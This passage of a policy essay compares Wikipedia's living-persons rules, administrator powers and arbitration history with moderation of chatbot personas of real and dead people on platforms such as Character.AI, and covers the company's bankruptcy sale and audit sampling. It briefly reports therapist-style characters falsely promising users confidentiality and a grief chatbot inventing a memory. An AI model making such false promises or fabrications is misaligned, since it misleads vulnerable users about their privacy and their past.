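A blocklist is especially important because users create so many characters. The company told Nolan that users create "hundreds of thousands of new Characters" every day. That is at least ten times the average rate implied by the reported total of 18 million, perhaps because the total leaves out deleted characters. If the higher figure is right, even a large team couldn't review every new character by hand.

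The personas of Setzer came to light about thirteen months after his death. That is within Wikipedia's two-year maximum, but a one-year extension would have expired a few weeks earlier. Nolan also mentions chatbots of two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, which the BBC reported on in October 2024. Russell took her own life after viewing suicide-related content online, and two teenagers murdered Ghey.

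| Person | Died | Persona reported | Time since death | Within one year? | Within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente | February 2006 | October 2024 | 18 years 8 months | No | No |
| Molly Russell | November 2017 | October 2024 | 6 years 11 months | No | No |
| Brianna Ghey | February 2023 | October 2024 | 20 months | No | Yes |
| Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | March 2025 | 13 months | No | Yes |

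A platform using Wikipedia's longest period would have covered only two of these four teenagers, and one using a year would have covered none. Four cases that reached the press are not enough to establish how long after a death most personas appear.

### Why the harm may not fade

A false sentence about a dead person does less damage as fewer people read it, which is part of the case for letting the extra protection lapse. Jennifer Crecente's persona had very few users, but finding it harmed her father, and finding it in 2034 would probably have been as bad for him as finding it in 2024.

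A persona also keeps producing new material. A murder victim's family may eventually learn to live with a newspaper's account of her death, but a persona based on her can give new details whenever someone asks. A more convincing voice would make this harder for a parent to hear.

As time passes, fewer people are left who can correct a persona's mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes research at Fudan University in Shanghai with 26 people who had each spent at least a month talking to simulations of people they had lost. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. It said that the day had been windy and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck instead of wearing it. The woman couldn't remember this and could no longer check with her grandmother. She asked the researchers whether she had forgotten it or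 the chatbot had made it up.

The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper, which SmarterArticles also discusses. It differs from the harm Drew Crecente suffered because it affects people who chose to use the chatbot. It may also get worse as their own memories weaken.

Some mourners evidently find these chatbots comforting. In *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, Hulick (2026) reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making them feel real. The scarf story could have both comforted the granddaughter and distorted her memory. If she understands that risk, a platform has little reason to stop her from talking to a private persona of her grandmother, but it has much more reason to stop a stranger from publishing one.

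The harm must fade eventually, since nobody alive knew Oscar Wilde and his persona can hardly upset his family the way Jennifer Crecente's upset hers. But it seems to depend more on whether people who loved the person are still alive than on how many years have passed since the death. Some of the people who loved a murdered teenager could easily live another seventy years.

### Other time limits

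OpenAI tried a limit based on how recently someone had died, but never said how long after a death it applied. In September 2025 it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app. Users could control whether others made videos of them, but the app allowed fake footage of many dead celebrities, including Princess Diana and Kurt Cobain, without explicit consent, according to Michigan Public (2025).

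Families soon complained, and OpenAI responded that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not clarify what "recently" meant. The word didn't fit the people whose children were protesting, since Robin Williams had died in 2014 and Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

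Nine days after the Axios report, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paused videos of King at his estate's request. In a joint statement with the estate, the company again offered to honor such requests, but it dropped the word "recently" and with it the undefined time limit. Families still had to discover the videos before they could object. A law review article, *Forgiveness Before Permission*, criticizes OpenAI for allowing depictions of dead celebrities by default, which let users flood the app with videos of King.

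There was little time to see whether the policy worked. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI shut it down because it used too much computing power, not because of the dispute over the dead. OpenAI may have to settle the question again, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company wants to bring Sora back.

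Some US states set much longer periods. In California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. New York allows 40 years and Indiana 100, while some states give heirs no such rights. These laws mainly protect the commercial value of a famous name or face, so they help the estates of film stars much more than the parents of a murdered student. The rights also last long enough for a grandchild who never met the star to profit from them.

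Other legal protections stop at death. People generally can't sue for defamation over statements about the dead, and the EU's data protection law doesn't cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. If Clark died, her family would have fewer legal ways to remove her persona than she has now.

Scholars have also proposed asking people before they die. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that already build simulations of the dead from emails, photographs and voice recordings. Someone who hands over those files while alive can say how they may be used. In 2024 two Cambridge researchers, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, argued that the people who will talk to the simulation should also have to consent. They imagined a dying parent who secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a chatbot of themselves.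 The children find it exhausting but can't cancel it, because the contract was their parent's. The researchers want companies to offer a respectful way to retire such chatbots, perhaps with a digital funeral.

Their proposals suit services that families choose to use. They can't help with personas like Jennifer Crecente's, because she died years before anyone could have asked her about chatbots. Platforms need a default for people who never said whether they would consent to a persona, and for private people the default should be not to allow one.

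### A rule for personas of the dead

A platform that bars public personas of private people without their consent should keep that rule after they die, and it doesn't need to set a time limit. Setzer and Crecente became known to the public because of how they died, which would rarely justify even an article under Wikipedia's one-event rule. Any close relative should be able to have such a persona removed, no matter how long ago the person died. An obituary that names the relative would usually be enough proof of the relationship.

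Relatives may disagree about a persona. Suppose a widow publishes one of her husband and his sister objects. If he consented and the platform confirmed it while he was alive, the persona can stay public. Otherwise, the platform should take it down and let the widow keep a private copy.

Public figures are different, because people have good reasons to discuss, teach about and mock them after they die. A time limit is useful for them. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of each day's notable deaths, which a platform could automatically compare with its personas of public figures. Without such a check, a persona of a singer who died hours ago may tell fans that she is looking forward to her next tour, because the model's training data predates her death.

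For the first month after someone dies, when attention is highest, a platform could close their persona to new users until a moderator has checked it. Fans who already talk to it every day could continue, since closing it without warning might upset them while they are grieving. The persona would need to drop character when asked about the death and report only what reliable sources have published.

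The platform should refuse to invent details about how a public figure died. Two years is a reasonable period for this restriction, and it could be longer if an inquest or a trial is still going on. The platform should refuse to invent accusations against her husband for as long as he lives. Her death doesn't change the fact that she never consented to sexual role-play, so the platform should continue to bar it.

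The family of someone who has recently died should be able to report false claims and ask for a review, but not to veto the persona. With a veto, a dead president's children could remove satire about the president's record for decades. OpenAI's final rule for Sora came close to allowing that.

Consent given before death should also have limits. The platform should ask people when they want their persona to close and who may close it sooner. It should also ask what should happen if the company is sold, as Character.AI may soon be, because someone who trusted the old owner can't be asked about the new one after they die. Unless they agreed to a transfer in advance, the persona should close when the company is sold and stay closed until their family agrees to reopen it.

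## Giving moderators discretion and holding them to account

Rules about real people leave a lot to judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a teaching prize makes Emma Clark a public figure, or whether a joke about a senator accuses her of a crime. On Wikipedia, a single administrator can often make these decisions, and other people check them afterward.

### What one administrator can do alone

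Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, an administrator who finds a clear violation can protect the page, block whoever is responsible, or delete a whole biography first and discuss it later. Administrators normally must not use these powers in disputes they are part of, but the policy makes an exception for clear violations. For example, an administrator who has spent a month rewriting a novelist's article can still block someone who keeps adding an unsourced claim that the novelist took an overdose. If the violation is less clear, the administrator should ask an uninvolved colleague to look at it.

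"Involved" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The Arbitration Committee explained it in its 2015 GamerGate case, which arose from a bitter online dispute about women in the video game industry. Administrators don't become involved by warning an editor, explaining the rules or making minor edits. Otherwise, anyone could disqualify an administrator just by getting a warning from them.

However, nobody has defined "clear". All fourteen active arbitrators in the GamerGate case supported a principle acknowledging that there is no objective standard. Under that principle, administrators may make occasional mistakes but can lose the role for consistently or egregiously poor judgment. That's probably the best a written rule can do. An administrator who dislikes a politician may still be slow to notice violations in that politician's article.

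Ordinary editors have a smaller power of the same kind, because removals under the living-persons policy are exempt from the limit of three reverts a day. Suppose an editor deletes a sentence about a mayor's treatment for alcoholism five times in one afternoon. If the sentence has no source, the exemption plainly covers all five removals. If it cites a local news site that the editor considers unreliable, the exemption depends on whether the site really is a poor source, which is usually what the two sides dispute. Editors keep disputing the exemption's scope because an editor who misjudges a source can be blocked for edit warring, but exempting every removal an editor sincerely thought was justified would let anyone use the exemption to win an argument about a biography.

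### The disputed deletions of 2007

In spring 2007, Wikipedia editors debated deleting an article about a Chinese teenager whose photograph strangers had pasted into joke pictures. The photograph dated from 2003, when the teenager was 16. According to The Signpost, the subject was an adult by the time the English-language press covered the story and had apparently cooperated with reporters, though in a spirit of "making the best of the situation".

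The dispute grew when the administrator Newyorkbrad deleted the articles on two boys whom police had recovered from an alleged kidnapper. While editors argued about those deletions, Doc glasgow and other administrators deleted articles about more children. Some of these children had been kidnapped, abused or murdered, and others had been born with rare medical conditions.

Opponents took several of these deletions to deletion review, but few of the articles were restored. Reviewers there concentrate on whether a deletion followed the right procedure, which made it an awkward place to argue about whether Wikipedia should have an article on a murdered child. The Signpost's *BLP, DRV, ARB, IRC* (2007) describes mounting frustration there. One of the most active objectors was Badlydrawnjeff, an editor whose user page identified him as an inclusionist.

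The misread comment about a deleted article and a Washington Post reporter came in the middle of this. Its author, an administrator called Night Gyr, lost administrator rights within an hour. The Arbitration Committee had set a precedent for acting that fast the previous September, when it removed another administrator for offering to publish deleted text that might contain private information. Night Gyr got the rights back three days later, after someone pointed out the mistake to the bureaucrats, a small group of editors who can grant the role.

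The emergency removal was reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong. If Night Gyr had been about to leak the text, an hour's delay could have done permanent damage, while losing administrator rights for a weekend does little harm. The mistake was also easy to correct because it was based on a written comment that other editors could reread. A persona platform's staff could make the same mistake about a colleague or a creator, but outsiders would rarely see enough to point it out.

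### How the powers grew

The Arbitration Committee took up the wider dispute on May 30, 2007, and decided it on July 2. In *Requests for arbitration/Badlydrawnjeff* (2007), it ruled nine to one that any administrator could delete a living person's biography on their own judgment if every version significantly violated the policy. Other editors could contest the deletion, but restoring the article required an actual consensus, and whoever wanted it back had to show that it complied with the whole policy.

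If editors can't agree in an ordinary deletion discussion, the article stays up, but under the 2007 ruling, a summarily deleted article stays deleted unless they agree to restore it. The committee also voted nine to two to adopt "do no harm" as a rule of thumb, though the standard in the living-persons policy ended up weaker.

The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2007) lists cautions or admonishments for two administrators, Night Gyr and Violetriga, who were told to avoid restoring content that others had deleted under the policy. Badlydrawnjeff was cautioned to follow the policy's letter and spirit. The outcome favored the administrators who had deleted the articles.

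A year later, the committee went further in a case called "Footnoted quotes". The Signpost's *BLP enforcement* (2008) reproduces the remedy, which let administrators use "any and all means at their disposal" to make articles comply with the living-persons policy. Administrators were supposed to counsel and warn an editor first. If that failed, they could ban the editor from biographies, block them for up to a year, or take any other measure they considered necessary.

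Many editors thought the committee was making policy, which isn't its job. One of them, WJBScribe, summed up the committee's reasoning as "We must do something. This is something, therefore we must do it." FloNight replied that the remedy mostly restated existing rules and added safeguards, such as warnings and a central log. Somebody then nominated the log for deletion, but the discussion closed in under an hour and the log stayed. Ten days after the case ended, nobody had used the new power.

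The critics had a point about the wording, since "any and all means" sets no limit. But FloNight was right to value the log, because an administrator's power to ban someone from biographies is much less worrying if other people can see each ban and the reason for it.

The next big arbitration case on Wikipedia, Manipulation of BLPs in 2011, added no powers. It grew out of arguments about biographies connected with "cults" and new religious movements. The committee made no findings against individual editors, and one arbitrator commented that it "probably was not a case worth taking in the first place". The committee urged administrators and other experienced editors to be more proactive and to watch the noticeboard for problems with biographies. It also condemned people who use Wikipedia's links and templates to push an attack on a living person up the search results.

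Administrators now get their special powers over biographies from a contentious-topic designation, which the committee can give to any subject with unusually persistent disruption. More than twenty subjects have one, including abortion, climate change and the Arab–Israeli conflict. The designation for biographies covers material about living and recently dead people, including passages about them on other pages, such as a paragraph about the mayor in an article on his town.

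### Imposing a restriction and appealing it

Suppose an editor keeps adding rumors about a footballer's mental health to her article. Under Wikipedia's contentious topics procedure, as it stood in December 2025, anyone can leave the editor a standard notice explaining that stricter rules apply to biographies. If the editor didn't know about those rules, an administrator can normally give only a logged warning. The administrator must also consider whether an ordinary block or page protection would be enough.

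If the rumors continue after the notice, a single uninvolved administrator can impose a restriction from a standard set, such as barring the editor from writing about the footballer. The administrator can also restrict the page by locking it or limiting how often anyone may revert. Anything outside the standard set needs a rough consensus of administrators on the arbitration enforcement noticeboard, after at least 24 hours of discussion.

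The administrator must tell the editor the reason for the restriction and how to appeal, then record it in Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log, which anyone can read. Page protections go in a separate log.

The restriction stays in force while the editor appeals. They can ask the administrator to reconsider, then ask for a review on a noticeboard, and finally go to the Arbitration Committee. Reviewers on the noticeboard should lift the restriction if it didn't follow the procedure, wasn't reasonably necessary when the administrator imposed it, or is no longer necessary. The committee gives administrators more leeway and generally steps in only if the restriction broke the rules or was an unreasonable use of discretion, or if there is a compelling reason for the full committee to act.

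One administrator can therefore impose a restriction, but overturning it against that administrator's wishes takes a clear consensus on a noticeboard or a majority of the committee. Another administrator who cancels it on their own authority may lose the role. This favors whoever acts first, as the 2007 ruling did. It protects the footballer, but it is hard on an editor whom an administrator has wrongly barred. The procedure partly makes up for this by letting any administrator lift a restriction after a year if a colleague imposed it alone.

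The committee can also remove administrators who break its rules. They must not impose these restrictions when they are involved in the dispute, repeatedly fail to explain or log their decisions, or impose grossly disproportionate restrictions. The rule on involvement is stricter than the living-persons policy's own rule on blocks for clear violations. The committee has enforced it in other cases. In 2014, an announcement on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard reported a remedy concerning the rights of an administrator, Nightscream, who had repeatedly broken the rule.

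### Do the extra powers help?

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study of whether these powers reduce disruption or drive editors away. The closest evidence covers only one of these powers, page protection, which on average made almost no difference to article quality.

A good study would be difficult. The committee designates subjects because they are in turmoil, and some of that turmoil would die down anyway. The designation for biographies also covers every living person, so there is no comparable group without it. A researcher could use the log to compare similar editors who did and didn't receive a restriction, but administrators presumably restrict the worst offenders, so the two groups would differ from the start.

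Workload probably limits administrators more than the rules do. There are so few of them that they probably never look at most biographies unless somebody complains. A restriction also takes far more effort than a revert, because the administrator has to check that the editor knew about the rules, write a notice, log the decision and perhaps defend it through three stages of appeal. Some may use an ordinary block instead because it is less trouble. That would leave a weaker public record, though it isn't clear how often it happens.

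### Who would decide on a persona platform?

A persona platform could give this kind of discretion to paid staff, volunteers or classifiers, which are software that sorts personas into allowed and forbidden.

| | Paid staff | Volunteers | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | From hours to months, depending on staffing and publicity | Minutes for obvious cases, a week or more for debates | Seconds |
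| Consistency | Fairly good with training and written rules | Depends on who turns up | Good on near-identical cases, but one mistake can affect thousands |
| Incentives | Their employer earns money from popular personas | No pay, but they have favorites and rivals | Set by whoever trains the software and chooses how strict it is |
| Openness | Decisions usually private | Mostly public on Wikipedia | Private unless the company publishes its rules and error rates |

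Paid staff are the obvious choice because they can handle private complaints and the company can hold them to confidentiality. But they don't always act quickly. Character.AI acted on Jennifer Crecente's persona the day her uncle complained publicly, yet it left another chatbot up for months after researchers reported it. Emma Clark will wait a long time if staff respond faster to people with more followers.

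Staff also have a conflict of interest that Wikipedia's administrators don't. An administrator loses nothing by deleting a popular biography. On Character.AI, a few very popular characters draw most of the chats, so a moderator who removes one removes part of what the company sells. A manager can make moderators lenient without ordering it, by asking for a second opinion on every popular persona and never on an unpopular one.

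Wikipedia's rule on involvement would help. Anyone who has created or promoted a persona, or whose pay depends on how much people use the service, shouldn't decide whether the persona stays. The product leader at Meta who built two chatbots of Taylor Swift would plainly have been involved. The company would still have an interest in keeping popular personas, so people should also be able to appeal decisions on complaints about those personas to someone outside the company. Meta already has the Oversight Board for some of its content decisions, but a platform as short of money as Character.AI couldn't afford a body like that. A few outside reviewers, paid for a fixed term and free to publish their decisions, might be enough.

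Volunteers would cost less than staff and know more about the characters. A K-pop fan can tell in seconds that a supposedly fictional singer called "Jimmin" is a real singer with an extra letter in the name. But fans may protect personas of people they love, or report those made by a rival creator. Volunteers also should not see Clark's complaint, her email address or anyone's private chats. And few would probably do hard, unpleasant work for free so that a company could sell subscriptions, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers maintain something that everyone can use. A persona platform could still ask its users for evidence, such as proof that somebody is a public figure, and leave the decision to staff.

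Only classifiers are fast enough to look at everything. They are also good at some narrow tasks, like telling a news report from a blog, but have done worse at judging neutrality. Their errors add up. If users create 200,000 characters a day and a classifier wrongly hides 1% of them, it makes 2,000 mistakes a day. If a quarter of those creators appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, the platform needs about ten people just to correct the classifier's mistakes.

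Platforms can afford to divide this work between a classifier and staff. The classifier can hide personas of private people and flag political satire without hiding it. A staff member should then decide whether to delete the persona, and a different staff member should hear the appeal.

Wikipedia favors whoever acts first, which is a good model for personas of private people. If two moderators disagree about whether Clark has really consented, her persona should stay hidden. The same approach works poorly for senators, because one cautious moderator could remove a joke that most of their colleagues would have kept. If reviewers are split over satire of a public figure, the platform should restore the persona.

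The rule about awareness partly applies to character platforms. A platform can hide a persona without warning its creator, but it shouldn't ban a user who didn't know that JanitorAI, for example, treats a streamer differently from a film star. A warning with a link to the rule would be fairer. Account restrictions could also become easier to lift after a year, as on Wikipedia, but the removal of Clark's persona shouldn't become easier to reverse, because she still won't have consented.

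### A public log that doesn't name the victim

Platforms seldom publish individual moderation decisions. A company may report that it removed 40,000 characters in a quarter, but a creator can't tell from that number whether moderators treated their persona like similar ones.

Copying Wikipedia's log exactly would be a mistake, because strangers who read "Emma Clark, persona removed after complaint" would learn that the persona existed and that she was upset about it. The platform could instead publish: "Private person, school named in greeting, no confirmed consent. Hidden by software December 1, deleted by a moderator December 2, appeal rejected December 12." Clark's pupils might recognize the case, but nobody else would.

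The entry should normally include a public figure's name. If a senator's staff have persuaded the platform to remove six satirical personas in a month, voters ought to be able to see that. Entries about sexual role-play should leave the name out, because it could draw the attention of people who would like to make another such persona.

Each moderator could appear in the log under a permanent number instead of a name. Outsiders could then notice a suspicious pattern, such as moderator 14 rejecting almost every complaint about popular personas, while strangers would find it harder to harass the moderator. An outside reviewer would need access to the full files to judge whether any one decision was right, because the log has too little detail.

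### When the rules belong to a company that is for sale

All these safeguards depend on whoever owns the platform, and Character.AI may have a new owner by the end of the month. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports estimated assets and liabilities between $50 million and $100 million. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company told users it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid.

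Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first offer for the platform, bidding $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the buyer was formed a day before the bid and would face no privacy limits under the deal. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed.

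Forty-two attorneys general objected and wanted any buyer to remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments. In a release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California's attorney general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

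Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, with a higher bid that included $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the company's technology, without the app or the chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, saying the information would move with the platform, and described the buyer as committed to its safety and privacy standards. The sale leaves out the accounts of users under 18, which answers part of the objection. Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve the sale, and the company expects to close it around December 31. If the deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

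The company has a reasonable argument that users would lose more if their accounts didn't move. But the people the personas imitate have no accounts, and nobody asked them about the move. The chat histories may include thousands of sexual conversations with an imitation of the same singer. According to the California release, the data also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, so the new owner would get at least some of Character.AI's moderation records. It isn't clear whether the new owner would also get complaints from people like Clark or the blocklist meant to stop new personas of Sewell Setzer, or whether it would keep using that list.

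Deleting the chats might not remove everything. In a letter to the judge, the Consumer Federation of America argued that users' conversations are built into the company's language models, and noted precedents for requiring companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the federation didn't ask for any particular order. With the letter, it enclosed a study in which all five of the "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters tested told a researcher that their conversation was confidential. The characters had no power to make that promise, and the company's new owner could hardly be expected to know about it.

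Character.AI is also seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally protects the buyer from the seller's old liabilities. Someone harmed by a persona in 2025 might have to seek money from what remains of the bankrupt company, while the new owner runs the same service with the same characters.

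Wikipedia would be easier to rescue. The Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers, but anyone may copy the articles, the policies and most of the public records, including the arbitration cases and the log of restrictions. If the Foundation collapsed, volunteers could start again elsewhere with the same rules and a good record of how administrators had applied them. They would probably lose the deleted pages and the private correspondence with subjects, though some of those subjects would benefit from the loss.

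A persona platform can prepare for a sale by publishing its rules and its anonymized log under a license that lets others keep copies. With the subjects' permission, it could also give its fingerprints of deleted pictures to an independent body, so that other services could keep blocking those pictures if the platform closed. It should promise people who complain that it will delete their files before any sale unless they agree to a transfer. Character.AI's case suggests that a promise in a privacy policy may not be enough, so the safest course is to keep very little in those files. Once a moderator has confirmed who Clark is, for example, the platform can delete her emails and keep only what it needs to recognize her persona if it comes back.

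## Measuring whether the rules work

A public log can show what moderators did with Emma Clark's persona, but not how many similar personas they never found.

The rules are working if people see fewer false or harmful statements about real people, and if each one disappears sooner. Moderators should protect obscure people as well as they protect famous ones, and women as well as men, and rarely remove anything legitimate. A platform has to measure all of these results together, because it can easily improve one by making another worse. For example, deleting every persona with an ordinary full name would remove Clark's, but it would also remove thousands of invented teachers.

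### Why Wikipedia's record is hard to read

The living-persons policy of December 2005 covered every living person on English Wikipedia at once, so there was no similar group without the policy to compare against. That same month, Wales stopped people without accounts from creating articles, and volunteers began patrolling new pages in November 2007. If false claims about living people had halved by 2010, nobody could have said which change caused the drop.

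Wikipedia was also improving in general. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, used software to find sentences that needed a citation but didn't have one. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of such sentences fell by about 20 percentage points, both on random pages and on the most-viewed ones. Bias in articles on US politics also declined over Wikipedia's first ten years, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. In a simple before-and-after study of biographies, some of this general improvement would look like an effect of the living-persons policy.

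Counting removals doesn't measure whether the rules work. After Wales persuaded editors to delete doubtful claims instead of tagging them, deletions could have risen even while the number of false claims fell. The count also leaves out anyone who reads a warning and decides not to post a lie about a neighbor, because that person makes no edit.

Comparing biographies of living and dead people doesn't isolate the effect of Wikipedia's policy on living people, because the living also have rivals, fans and publicists, and new stories about them keep appearing. This limits what can be concluded from Kalla and Aronow's test on former senators, which included both groups, and from Huq and Ciampaglia's finding that editors nominate living people's biographies for deletion sooner. Following the same people before and after they die doesn't help much either, because a death brings many new readers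 and editors just as the policy's protection weakens.

A rule that changed for one group and not another would be more useful. The seven-day rule of 2010 applied to unsourced biographies of the living but not of the dead. A researcher could measure how far the number of unsourced biographies fell in each group and subtract one fall from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule. They probably wouldn't have, because the mass deletions and cleanup drives of early 2010 were also aimed at living people. Another candidate is the period from April 2021 to January 2024, when protection for the recently dead depended on consensus. But so few editors noticed that change that it may not have affected how they edited.

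The best option is probably to compare language editions that adopted living-persons policies in different years, much as Tran and colleagues did with Flagged Revisions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for living-persons policies.

### A list of banned sources

In 2018 Wikipedia's editors set up a list of sources they had argued about repeatedly, with a verdict on each. In a good study of this narrower rule, Baigutanova and colleagues looked at the sites with the two worst verdicts, which editors should generally not cite at all. The median time before somebody removed a citation to one of these sites fell from 146 days in the year before the site was listed to 45 days in the year after.

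The share of articles citing at least one of these 54 sites fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in 2022. Over the same period, the share citing sites on a much longer list of misleading news sources, compiled outside Wikipedia, stayed at 0.65%. That makes it less likely that editors were just getting stricter about all sources. The list probably didn't cause the whole drop, since editors added sites they were already unhappy with. Still, the difference suggests that volunteers act faster when a rule names exactly what to remove.

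The study reports that biographies, of living and dead people combined, were among the topics with the most citations to these sites, even though biographies have special rules. It doesn't test the living-persons policy.

Editors are much slower to correct a citation when nothing about it looks wrong. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research on citations that editors had added before a journal retracted the paper. The median correction took 3.68 years.

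### Planting false claims

Researchers can also measure how long false claims last by adding some themselves. In 2004, the professor Alexander Halavais deliberately added errors to Wikipedia, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed all the errors within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

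*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) reports a later test with worse results. In late 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus planted 36 small falsehoods in 35 articles, nearly all about philosophers. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 of them, including a claim that John Stuart Mill had a series of mistresses, which lasted nine minutes. They tagged three more as needing a citation and left the other 18 alone, including a claim that Nietzsche had considered burning unsold books for the insurance money. These counts come from the raw data, which Magnus published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*.

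Editors removed 15 claims, 14 of them within eight hours, and the median time to removal was about two hours. A claim that was still up after eight hours would probably stay up for a while.

Magnus tried to keep editors from connecting the claims, because someone who finds one lie can look up everything else posted from the same address. Two editors still made six of the 15 removals this way, each undoing three claims in a row. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, puts the share of claims caught by this kind of patrol at 20–25%. Someone who tells a single lie about a neighbor would leave no other lies to connect it to, so the removal rate of 42% may be too high for that case. Even if editors had found each claim independently, there were only 36, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%.

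The living-persons policy didn't apply because all the philosophers were dead. One editor tagged a claim that Spinoza had sold stolen jewelry but left it in the article. If Spinoza had been alive, the editor should have deleted the claim under the policy.

Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and "found surprisingly similar results". Wikipedia had since gained edit filters and a much better anti-vandalism bot, but these catch crude vandalism rather than subtler false claims, such as a sentence about Spinoza's jewelry.

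Readers may believe planted lies, other websites may copy them, and volunteers have to spend time removing them. Magnus limited the harm by choosing trivial claims about dead people. Nobody should run the same experiment on living people, because a more informative version would use lies closer to the Seigenthaler hoax, which could do more damage. Kalla and Aronow avoided most of this problem by adding true facts about senators.

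### How long hoaxes survive

Researchers can instead study lies that other people have told. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. It measured the time between a patroller's first check of each article and an editor flagging it.

| Time since the patroller's check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
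|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | About 99% |

Patrollers catch most hoaxes, but the rest can last a long time. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got three views a day, though 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each before anyone caught them.

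These figures make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they include only hoaxes that somebody found. When Kumar and colleagues ran a hoax-detecting program over Wikipedia's history, it picked out an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had been up for six years and 11 months.

The study also leaves out false claims about real people, which are the living-persons policy's main concern. It gives the claim about Seigenthaler and the Kennedy assassinations as an example, but excludes such claims because Wikipedia has no way to tag one in a mostly correct article. An article about an invented person is probably easier to catch than an invented arrest in a real novelist's biography.

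The study does include 960 genuine articles that editors flagged as hoaxes and later cleared. On average, these looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the hoaxes did, which suggests that editors had relied too much on appearance. Ordinary readers did the same in an experiment that asked them to tell a hoax from a genuine article without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoaxes were usually longer. A moderator could make the same mistake by trusting a persona because it is carefully written.

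### Drawing a sample of personas

An auditor of a persona platform should start with a random sample of all its personas. Checking only the most popular ones, or only those that people have complained about, would miss Clark's.

Outsiders can't easily draw such a sample because they have no complete list of characters. Lee and Joseph had to work outward from Character.AI's front page. A bug also kept their crawler from properly reading 193,570 characters whose long greetings pushed other text out of view, and they discarded nearly all of them. The platform should give the auditor a random sample of characters.

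Suppose the auditor checks 200 random personas and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all personas broke the rules, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/200, or 1.5%. Character.AI has 18 million chatbots, so even with this result, up to 270,000 of them could be breaking the rules.

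| Personas checked, with no violations | 95% upper bound | Violations still possible among 18 million | Reviewer time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 270,000 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,800 | 5,000 hours |

The auditor would spend most of that time checking dragons and anime characters. They could instead sample only personas with a real-looking name or a photograph. If these made up a fifth of the total, or 3.6 million, finding no violations in 200 checks would put the upper limit on violations among them at 54,000. But the auditor would learn nothing about the other 14.4 million, which might include "Miss C". So it is still worth checking a smaller sample of that group, even if it turns up very few violations.

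The narrower sample is more likely to contain violations, which would let the auditor estimate how many there are. If 12 of the 200 personas broke the rules, the estimate would be 6%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 10%, or roughly 110,000 to 360,000 of the 3.6 million personas. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that the platform had a serious problem.

An auditor who samples personas at random will still learn little about what most users see. In Lee and Joseph's data, a small group of personas draws more than 80% of the chats, but only about three of every 200 personas in a random sample would come from that group. The auditor also needs a second sample, in which personas are more likely to be selected the more people use them. The first sample shows how many people are depicted without permission, and the second shows how often users chat with those personas.

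### Testing conversations

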